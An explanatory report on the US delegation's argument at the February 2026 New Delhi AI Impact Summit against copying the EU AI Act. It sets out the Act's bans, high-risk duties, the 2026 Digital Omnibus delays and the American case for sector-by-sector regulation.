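# The US call at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit not to copy the EU's AI law

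## What the US delegation said in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in New Delhi. Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on artificial intelligence, cited the EU AI Act there as an example of what to avoid, according to Politico. This 2024 European Union law sets duties according to how risky an AI use or model is. American officials had already been criticising European technology rules at summits for a year. European leaders stand by the law. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, promoted it in his own speech in New Delhi, according to *Taking stock*, a review of the summit by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

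Sriram Krishnan was explaining policy he had worked on himself. He helped shape the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of summer 2025, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026), and worked on a national framework for regulating AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He left the White House in June 2026 and has since begun raising a venture fund of about $500 million to invest in AI companies, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. S. Krishnan, who also spoke at the summit, is a different person, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry.

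The Indian magazine Business Today (2026) gives the fullest account of Sriram Krishnan's panel on Wednesday 18 February. He told the audience that the administration had taken office thirteen months earlier wanting to embrace AI "with optimism", and that its action plan had three pillars. One was infrastructure, which meant making it easier to build the electricity supply and data centres that AI needs. Another was innovation, which meant letting OpenAI, Anthropic, the makers of Gemini and Grok, and future startups work without "the regulatory red tape that we used to see". He called both of these mainly domestic. The remaining pillar, which he thought most relevant to India, was that the world should use the American AI stack, the US government's name for American chips, models and applications offered together to other countries.

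His complaint about red tape was primarily about America. The companies he named are American, and "used to see" presumably refers to the previous administration's rules. Listeners had to infer any advice for India from that passage, though this was not hard. Patel (2026), in *US urges India to build on 'American AI stack'*, understood the White House to be telling allies such as India to use American infrastructure and regulate with a light touch.

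Much of what he said was a sales pitch. He expected the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to invest at least $600 billion in the United States in the following year, and thought that might be conservative. The same week, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke of nearly $700 billion in 2026 from the four largest American AI companies, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By comparison, Reliance and Adani, two of India's biggest conglomerates, pledged $210 billion between them at the summit, according to Jett and Perlo's *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026).

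Sriram Krishnan argued from this gap in spending that a country like India should take what America has already paid for and build services for its citizens on top. His example was a White House task force on education, which aims to bring AI into classrooms to help teachers, not replace them. The Indian news agency ANI quoted him in *US AI Advisor Urges India to Leverage American Innovation for Citizen Tools* (2026) as calling it a fact of life that all the leading model companies are American, and that Nvidia's and Google's chips are "the only game in town". His claim about the leading companies holds for the strongest models, but it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The advisory firm DGA Group observed in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that Chinese laboratories dominate open models, and that low costs make these models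 attractive in poorer countries.

He saw a role for Indian companies, which would add local languages and culture and run the models on computers in India so that answers come back quickly. He said none of this meant giving up "strategic autonomy". But he wanted the American stack to be "the bedrock that everyone builds on", and the word "bedrock" drew a backlash in India.

### The summit and the three before it

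Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened the summit on Monday 16 February. It ended on Friday 20 February according to the Indian state broadcaster, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but on the Saturday according to FPF. It was the largest AI summit yet, as Perrigo (2026) reported for Time. Jett and Perlo put registrations at over 250,000 and DGA Group at over 300,000. FPF counts 600,000 attendees, perhaps because many people were counted once for each day they came. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

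At least 20 heads of state and government attended, including Macron and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. So did about 60 ministers and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jensen Huang of Nvidia cancelled at the last minute, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his speech. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, and China, where the week fell on the Lunar New Year holiday, sent few senior people. Some of those attending told Jett and Perlo that they saw fewer policymakers than at earlier summits. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by two participants from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

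The summit series began with a focus on AI safety. In November 2023 the British government invited a small group of officials and executives to Bletchley Park, mainly to discuss whether the most advanced AI might threaten human existence. The aim was for governments to act together against such dangers. Safety was still the theme when South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. India chose the word "impact" and could present itself as the first host in the Global South, with an agenda of spreading AI to people who do not yet have it. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after.

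Safety was still discussed in New Delhi, but less prominently and in vaguer terms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, presented the International AI Safety Report, an expert panel's survey of the evidence. At side events, people talked a good deal about AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The political leaders and executives on the main stages mostly did not, according to DGA Group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI signed voluntary commitments on data about how AI affects jobs and on testing models in more languages. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI, described this to Jett and Perlo as a "very expansive view of what safety means", though the commitments could also be seen as addressing a different subject.

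The Trump administration had pushed for that change. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, as GZERO Media (2025) reported. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and asked for more of a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations, according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). European heads of government were in the audience. For the Associated Press, Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI. What Sriram Krishnan reportedly said in New Delhi a year later was therefore in line with the administration's earlier position. This time, however, the audience included many governments that had yet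 to decide what rules, if any, to write.

### Who spoke for Washington

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the highest-ranking American at the summit. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says he was accompanied by Jacob Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India. It does not list Sriram Krishnan, who was a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. Kratsios took the same position as Krishnan when he addressed the summit on Friday 20 February, telling the other governments that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

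Later that Friday, Sriram Krishnan moderated a panel on American AI exports with Kimmitt and another Commerce official, Brendan Remington. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports* (2026), Remington said the government hoped to have groups of companies offer foreign buyers the American stack as complete systems in small, medium and large sizes, from which a country could pick the parts it wanted. Krishnan was again enthusiastic about AI in education, particularly a tutor that never tires and speaks the pupil's language.

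The delegation also offered inducements. The Commerce Department would include the leading AI companies of partner countries in the American export packages. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would send people with technical skills to help use AI in public services, and the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank for countries that cannot easily afford the technology. That day, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips.

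A country that copied the EU AI Act would mostly be applying it to the American products that these officials had come to sell. This gives the US a commercial reason to dislike such laws, but it does not settle whether the laws are bad for the countries that adopt them.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Participants at each summit in the series have tried to agree on a joint statement. At Bletchley Park, 28 signatories endorsed one that was mostly about safety. In Paris, more than 60 countries signed, but the United States did not, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2025). Britain did not sign in Paris either, but both countries signed the New Delhi statement.

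The text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published in full, is short. It has seven headings, which the Indian hosts called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under nearly every heading, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" some project, and they label almost all of these projects voluntary. The projects include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries might copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers. In the passage on security, the signatories refer to "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They took on no legal duties. The words "safety", "risk" and "regulation" do not occur in the text.

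The negotiators seem to have pushed for changes to the summit's language. The hosts had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the talks. "Inclusivity", a main theme of Modi's speech, was dropped altogether. DGA Group, which reported both changes, attributed them to external pressure but did not say whose.

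The number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration grew in the weeks after the summit. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, had expected at least 70. The official figure on 21 February was 88 countries and international organisations (The Pioneer had 81 in its headline and 88 in its text). The figure of 89, which still circulates, comes from reports over the next few days, such as MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Another had joined by 12 March, when Brookings wrote that the United States had signed along with 91 others. The foreign ministry's numbered list also has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, including China, Russia and Iran,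 plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The United States signed this declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The two Brookings participants thought the signature might show some openness to international cooperation, as long as it stays voluntary. That may be so, but the administration may also have signed because the declaration contained little for it to object to, which would explain the facts equally well. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the wording on security closely matches the administration's own positions. The one passage that fits them poorly is about the energy AI consumes, since Kratsios had complained in his speech of "risk-focused obsessions" such as climate. Even there, the signatories only welcome voluntary guiding principles.

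The European Union and all 27 of its member states also signed, although the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the projects because it thought they duplicated work at the United Nations. They could sign alongside the United States without giving up anything in the AI Act, because the declaration leaves every signatory free to copy that law or ignore it.

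## What the EU AI Act requires and what copying it would mean

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. It mostly regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A few uses are illegal, while high-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. For chatbots and deepfakes, companies mainly have to disclose that AI is involved. Most other software, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained only these tiers. The member states and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. The full text, as amended in July 2026, is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),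 a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. The law covers a provider wherever it is based, including an American or Indian company, if it sells its system in the EU or the system's output is for use there. It does not cover military and national-security systems, systems built purely for scientific research, or people using AI privately. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless their use is high-risk, illegal or subject to the transparency duties.

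### Banned uses

The original Act banned eight practices. Companies may not sell or use AI that manipulates people, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Nobody may score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did. It is also illegal to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, to scrape faces from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database, or to use people's faces or bodies to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

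The remaining ban covers police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, and it has large exceptions. A member state may allow police to use these tools to search for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an attack or another serious threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

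Such qualifications make the bans narrower than they sound in summary. Ordinary advertising, for example, would rarely count as illegal manipulation, because the technique has to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and be likely to cause them significant harm.

Since 2 December 2026 it has also been illegal to use AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The company behind an image generator breaks this rule if it intended the system for such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the company has no adequate safeguards. A general image generator with working safeguards remains legal.

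### High-risk systems and their duties

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Cars, trains and aircraft are on a separate list, to which the 2026 amendments added machinery. The AI Act's duties do not apply directly to AI in these products, but officials must take those duties into account when they write each industry's rules. To that extent the Act relies on sector-specific regulation, which its critics often recommend in its place.

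The other high-risk systems are for specific uses that the Act lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for instance, it lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the detection of financial fraud.

A system on this list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself, but must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for the exemption.

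The provider of a high-risk system has to do the following.

The provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system before sale against metrics it chose in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

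The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. If other data are not enough to do this, it may process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions.

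The provider must have technical documentation ready before the system goes on sale and keep it for ten years. An authority must be able to judge from it whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must supply.

Logging means the system automatically records events while it runs, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

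Human oversight depends partly on the system's design, which must let the people in charge understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. The Act sets no fixed minimum. The system must also cope with errors and resist attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data.

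Conformity assessment is the check that all of this has been done. In seven of the eight areas, all except biometrics, the provider carries out the check itself, though the Commission can change this later. For biometric systems, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such work. Products such as medical devices go through the assessment already required by the laws that cover them. At the end, the provider signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

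Deployers have less to do. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

### Transparency and general-purpose models

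The transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, although for satire and art a discreet notice is enough. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on them, according to the law firm COBALT (2026).

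Companies that make general-purpose AI models have four basic duties. They must write technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see, and tell companies that build on their model what it can and cannot do. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Makers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

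Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it is about as capable as the most advanced models in existence. Because this is difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about twelve days for this. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

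The maker of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The maker must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The maker does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can demand access to it afterwards and can require the maker to restrict or withdraw it.

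### Enforcement and fines

In each member state, market surveillance authorities inspect AI systems much as their counterparts inspect other products. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The companies that Sriram Krishnan named in New Delhi make both models and the chatbots based on them, so they deal mainly with the AI Office.

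The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by makers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3 per cent, and for giving misleading information to the authorities, it is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For start-ups and other small companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion for breaching its duties on a high-risk system, while one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

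### The Digital Omnibus and the present timetable

When Sriram Krishnan spoke in February 2026, most of the duties on high-risk systems had not begun to apply. They were due to start that August, but the Commission had already proposed a delay. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

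The part on AI is now law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the member states' governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The new regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay by saying that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according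 to the European Parliament's researchers. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and these were still a draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

As of December 2026, the timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models; most rules on penalties |
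| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose AI models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
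| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendments delayed much more than they removed. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now need only take measures to support this. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Some relief for small companies, such as simplified documentation, now extends to somewhat larger ones. Where a product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can decide that the overlapping parts of the AI Act don't apply.

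The amended Act keeps the eight areas and the main duties on high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the risk-based approach as unchanged. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). A government that copied the Act today would still copy nearly all of the original duties, though critics can fairly point to the delay.

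### An Indian start-up with a German customer

Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru sells a manufacturer in Germany a tool that ranks job applicants. The start-up is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. Keeping the software on servers in India would not change this, because the manufacturer uses the rankings in Germany.

The tool is high-risk because the employment list in Osborne Clarke's text includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The start-up might argue that its tool only does preparatory work for a human recruiter, but that argument would fail because ranking people by their personal data is profiling. If the tool also judged candidates' emotions from video interviews, it could well fall under the ban on reading emotions at work, so the start-up would do best to leave that feature out.

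Before the sale, the start-up has to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents available to the authorities. It must then meet the requirements for high-risk systems, of which those on data would probably be the hardest. A model trained on Indian CVs may score German apprenticeships wrongly, and one trained on a company's past hiring may repeat the company's prejudices. So the start-up needs data that fit German applicants, and it has to test whether the tool marks down groups such as women or older people. It must also design the tool so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and override it.

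If the start-up has built its tool on an American company's general-purpose model, that company must give it information about the model's abilities and limits, but the start-up is still responsible for the finished tool. Sriram Krishnan recommended this kind of business to India, with local companies building services on the American stack. In Europe, the Indian company would have to do most of the paperwork required for high-risk systems.

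The start-up assesses the tool itself, without an outside inspection before it goes on sale. It signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark and enters the tool in the EU database. Afterwards, the responsible German market surveillance authority can demand the documents and logs and have the tool taken off the market. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

The German firm has to tell applicants that it is using the tool, and inform its workers and their representatives if the tool affects them. It must also assign trained people to oversee the tool, and it must keep the logs. A rejected applicant can ask the firm to explain what part the tool played in the decision. If the firm resold the tool under its own name, it would become the provider and take over the start-up's duties.

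Most of this will apply only from 2 December 2027. A tool on the market before then is exempt from the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design. That gives the start-up an incentive to sell early, although few software companies can keep a product unchanged for long. EU data-protection law applies to the applicants' data in the meantime.

### Three ways to copy the law

A government could copy the EU's whole law, only its risk categories, or only individual duties. These three options would have very different consequences.

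Adopting the whole text would be difficult even for an enthusiastic government because much of the Act depends on other EU law. Its annex on products refers to about twenty other laws, covering goods such as toys and cable cars. The definitions of personal data and profiling come from the EU's data-protection regulation, and many of the inspectors' powers come from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Companies that dispute a fine from the AI Office go to the EU's Court of Justice. A country copying the Act would need its own equivalent of each. The Act is also still changing. A country that had adopted the 2024 text with its original dates would have started to enforce the rules for tools that assess job applicants in August 2026, sixteen months before the EU.

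A country that borrowed the EU AI Act's risk categories would ban a few uses of AI, attach duties to some sensitive ones, and leave the rest alone. It could decide for itself which uses belong in each category and what the duties are. For example, a government might classify AI for granting farm loans or allocating food rations as high-risk, and require only human oversight and a log. The cost to companies would depend mainly on how many uses the law listed and what it required for each, so its resemblance to the EU AI Act would be a poor guide to the burden.

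Individual duties are the easiest parts of the Act to copy. A country could require labels on deepfakes, ban apps that digitally undress people in photographs, or make the developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents. Such rules need an enforcer but not CE marks or notified bodies. A rule about labelling deepfakes would therefore avoid nearly all the objections to the Act's paperwork, which apply in full to a copy of the whole text.

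A country that copied the EU's law would lack some of the EU's leverage over foreign companies. These companies accept EU rules largely because they want to sell to about 450 million fairly rich people. If a small country made the same demands, companies might not offer their products there. India is in a stronger position because it has more than 1.4 billion people, though its customers have much less to spend.

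A copy of the law would also lack technical standards. Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and "sufficiently representative" are deliberately vague, and companies rely on standards to learn what they mean in practice. The EU still lacks most of these standards. If a country copied the law now, its companies would have to guess what these phrases require. The country could avoid this by waiting until the European standards exist and using them.

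Providers in most high-risk areas assess themselves, so the lack of assessment bodies would be a problem mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, which need outside assessors. The EU can accept foreign assessors only from countries with which it has an agreement.

Without such recognition, complying with an Indian copy of the Act would not entitle the Bengaluru start-up to sell in Germany. It could reuse much of its testing and documentation, but it would still have to appoint a European representative, sign the EU's declaration and register its tool in the EU's database.

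## The American case against copying the EU

Kratsios made the American argument most fully in his speech in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, but he did not mention the European Union. He had criticized Europe's approach six months earlier in Incheon, South Korea, at a ministerial meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. He said each government could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal" for American technology (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025).

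In New Delhi he left out the name and gave more of the reasoning. He argued that a government that bases its AI policy on speculative risks protects large companies and shuts out poorer countries, and that each country should govern AI for itself. In his view, people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it and know the rules, and rules written for each field achieve this better than central control.

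### Speculative risks, incumbents and poorer countries

Kratsios thinks governments could lose the benefits of AI through fear. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks could have been the foundation of an age of abundance but which countries neglected for decades. On this view, caution deprives people of cures and cheap energy, though nobody sees the loss. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and similar forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He also thinks officials who control AI centrally in the name of safety could use it for "tyrannical control".

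Kratsios also said that a focus on safety and speculative risks weakens competition, "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. He did not explain how. The usual explanation for the point about incumbents is that much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Suppose that testing, documents and legal advice for one product cost €300,000. This is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of €1 billion, and 30 per cent for a start-up with sales of €1 million. A large company may therefore welcome a law it complains about in public, because the law keeps rivals out. Vance had said in Paris that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes this in its introduction.

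The argument fits the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, since the Bengaluru start-up would need many of the same tests and documents as a large software company. Simplified forms and lower maximum fines only partly make up for this. The argument does not fit the extra duties for the most powerful models, which fall mainly on incumbents because they apply above a threshold of computing power that few start-ups come near.

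"Speculative" is also a poor description of much of the Act. The rules on hiring and credit are largely about discrimination, which employers and banks practised long before they had AI. The word better fits the risk that an advanced model will help someone to build a weapon, because nobody knows how likely that is.

Kratsios said that poorer countries face two barriers to adopting AI that richer ones do not. The technology is expensive, because it needs data centres, chips and power stations, and they have too few people with the skills to use it. A law like the EU's could make both barriers worse. Checking companies' technical documentation would take engineers whom hospitals and banks also need, and foreign companies might stay out of a small market with demanding rules. But by Kratsios's account, a poor country with no AI law would still be short of money and engineers, and he offered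 no evidence of how much difference regulation makes.

### Trust, clear rules and regulation by sector

Kratsios called adoption the "critical bottleneck". He said AI could already transform many industries, but organisations are slow to use it. He blamed slow adoption in the United States mainly on a lack of trust and clear rules.

His position on trust was close to the European one. He said the public will trust AI only if there are "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest". He favoured some rules, and wanted American legislators to write a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property and safeguards workers, families and communities. The administration had taken a similar view in the Action Plan, which attributed slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust, complicated regulation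 and the absence of clear standards for managing AI and reducing its risks. A hospital may hesitate to adopt AI because it faces too many rules, or because those rules don't make clear what counts as a safe product.

Kratsios would make the rules clearer by updating existing ones for each use and sector. A company that makes software for reading X-rays already deals with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. A bank that scores borrowers is already overseen by financial regulators and subject to laws against discrimination in lending. Under sector-specific regulation, each regulator amends its rules to reflect how AI changes the risks it already knows about. Companies keep dealing with the same officials and can expect future rules to be "common-sense developments of today's".

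Under the White House's Action Plan, regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would help set up sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products quickly and agree to share the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, would bring together people from fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop standards for each field and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The plan, in the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also says regulators should explore using evaluations of AI systems when they apply existing law to AI.

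This approach appeals because it uses regulators' expertise. A medical regulator knows which errors kill patients and can set a limit for them. The EU's legislators had to cover exam marking and border control in the same law, so they wrote that accuracy must be "appropriate" and left the details to standards bodies, which are behind schedule.

The main weakness of regulating AI sector by sector is that general-purpose models do not belong to any one sector. Someone may ask the same chatbot about a rash, a lease and a tax return, and no single regulator of medicine, housing or tax is responsible for the model behind it. A company that sells to several industries may also find one law clearer than separate amended rules for each industry.

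The two sides' positions are also closer than they sound. Kratsios recommended "use-case and sector-specific regulation", and the EU's high-risk list is largely a list of use cases. Much of the disagreement is about whether every use on the list should carry the same duties.

The White House also acknowledged in the Action Plan that the most powerful models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", citing cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, to test models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also conceded, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

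In one case the administration wanted a binding rule. AI could make it easier to design dangerous germs, so the administration would require institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". The administration accepts a binding rule where the danger is specific and the remedy narrow, even though an epidemic caused by an AI-designed germ is as speculative as most of the risks that worry the EU. It disagrees with the EU mainly about how much one law should cover and how much of it should be compulsory.

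### From the Action Plan to Trump's speech in Shenzhen

Kratsios signed the Action Plan with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The plan, published on 23 July 2025, has the stated goal of American "global dominance" in AI. Federal agencies were to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, without interfering with "prudent laws".

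America's AI Action Plan complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. It told American diplomats to "vigorously advocate" approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. Sriram Krishnan and Kratsios were carrying out this seven-month-old policy when they gave regulatory advice in New Delhi.

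Kratsios presented the plan in Incheon two weeks after it appeared. On 14 January 2026 he urged a House subcommittee to adopt a single national rule book for AI, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*. He also told the subcommittee that NIST should have a robust role in setting standards for trustworthy AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At the end of January a senior State Department official said that Washington broadly supported India's light-touch approach and hoped the summit would inspire other countries to follow it, as Whitford reported in *India poised to be AI policy 'role model' at summit* (2026).

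In New Delhi, Kratsios also advised governments against international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice national self-determination. He said this before the leaders' statement came out, as the news agency AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then signed the statement, although it seems to be symbolic itself.

The United States was still urging countries to avoid Europe's approach in September, months after the summit, Axios (2026) reported. On 19 November, President Trump spoke about AI regulation to the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen, China. He described AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI, as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He then opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle SI", and said "we won't allow that to happen",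 according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

News outlets differ on whether Trump vowed to block "globalist" or "robust" regulation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) and the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) both give the word as "globalist". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) attributes the version with "robust" to White House pool reports, the notes that a few reporters in the room send to other reporters.

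"Globalist" seems more likely, since it matches what Kratsios had been saying, and a reporter typing fast is more likely to replace an unusual word with a common one than the reverse. Opposing "globalist" regulation means opposing rules made by international bodies, whereas opposing "robust" regulation would include any strict law a country makes for itself. IANS noted that Trump did not identify a specific rule in the excerpts the pool circulated.

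### What Washington offers instead

The American advice comes with an offer of technology. Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that the AI stack is too complex for any country to realistically make all of it alone, and that a country that tries will miss the market in the meantime. He wants countries to buy the best available parts now, while their own companies work on theirs, rather than put off using AI until they have built their own industry. By his figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, so American companies have a lot to lose from foreign rules.

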